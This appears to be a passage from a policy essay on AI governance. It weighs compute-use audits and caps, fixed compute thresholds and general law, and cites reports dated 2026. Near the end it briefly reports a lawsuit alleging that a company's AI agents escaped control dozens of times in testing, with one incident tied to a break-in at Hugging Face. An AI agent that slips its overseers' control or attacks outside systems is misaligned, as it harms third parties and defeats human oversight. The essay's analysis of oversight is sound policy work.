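| AI's effect on research speed | Evaluators with internal data and staff interviews | Nobody works without AI any more, so there is nothing to compare with |
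| Share of compute by purpose | An auditor with computer logs and chip purchase records | The same share pays for more research each year |

Outside evaluators have already tried one of these checks. Anthropic let METR examine its internal data for about 11 weeks and interview staff, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it access to their models, and it could do this work only because Anthropic invited it.

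### Disclosing how companies use their compute

The last row of the table comes from a separate proposal, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes figures on how the company divides its computing power. In one week of July 2026, safety work took about 6 per cent of its AI research compute and research led by AI took about 12 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research.

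Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe an audit in which a company would log every job on its chips, recording the user, chip type and hours. The company would then sort the jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that don't, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. They would also cap the share of compute that goes to making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI research by a year.

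This covers pretraining, reinforcement learning and small experiments, so a company gains nothing by moving work from one to another. It would also restrain the search for better algorithms. Larsen and colleagues worry that under a loss limit, companies would keep finding better algorithms without using them, and progress would jump once someone stole the algorithms or the limit ended.

But the categories are vague. Larsen and Dean admit that they can't define "capabilities" work precisely, and research on making a model follow instructions may make it both safer and more useful. Serving customers can also count as research if the company trains on the conversations.

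An amount set as a percentage of a company's compute also grows with the company. If that compute increased fourfold a year, 15 per cent of it after two years would be 2.4 times the company's entire supply at the start. A fixed number of chip-hours would avoid that, but the same chip-hours would produce more progress as algorithms improved.

### The case for fixed lines

Flexible rules depend on officials' judgement, which makes them harder for developers to predict. A developer can know before training whether a compute threshold will apply. If officials decide case by case, it may learn its duties only after spending the money, as Anthropic did with the order of June 2026.

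Fixed lines are also easy to apply. A 55 mph speed limit stops some safe driving and allows some dangerous driving, but it is much easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to "drive safely". The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer used this example to defend simple rules, and *The Governance Misspecification Problem* accepts the point. A small state agency can check a compute total far more easily than it can judge a dispute about what a model might do.

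Discretion also gives companies more to lobby for, and in AI they often know more than the regulator. The new measures in autumn 2026 came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and either would benefit from a limit that affected the other more. Companies also help write the bills. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety campaigners attacked Anthropic's leaked draft because they thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company promised to revise it. Company influence doesn't always weaken a rule. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face break-in.

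Legislators can limit discretion by making updates slow, but when Congress did that with computer exports, a home computer was above the notification level for a few months. They can instead write a formula that changes the threshold automatically. Nobody then has to lobby for or decide on each update, but legislators must choose in advance whether the threshold should rise with the largest models or fall as training becomes more efficient.

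The certainty of a fixed threshold is most useful when the threshold serves only as a first filter, and less useful when it decides what is legal or when a model it misses could do great harm.

### The case for general law

Some lawyers would rely less on special rules of any kind. Fraud, negligence and discrimination are illegal whatever tools people use, and Brookings quotes Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, as saying, "There is no AI exception to the laws on the books." The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade" without mentioning any technology, and courts have applied it to railways, oil and software.

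General law can also cover conduct that a special rule misses. According to The Rupture Brief, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it had lost control of its agents at least 80 times in testing. The allegations include the attack on Hugging Face, so the state was able to sue over it despite the gap in SB 53's reporting duty. Compute figures could still help in such cases. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that a court might treat a very large training run as evidence that a developer should have foreseen harm.

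General wording can cause problems too. The main American law on computer hacking, passed in 1984, bans access "without authorization". Prosecutors used it against people who had broken a website's terms of service before courts narrowed its meaning. Forty years after the law passed, Amazon and Perplexity were arguing over whether a shopping agent or its user "accesses" a website.

The larger weakness of general law is that courts mostly act after somebody has been hurt, and a company that causes a catastrophe may not have enough money to pay for it. Victims also have to discover that an AI system was involved and prove what it did, which depends on records that companies may have no reason to keep. Special rules that require records, reports and outside inspections would therefore make general law more useful, even if they set no limits on AI itself.
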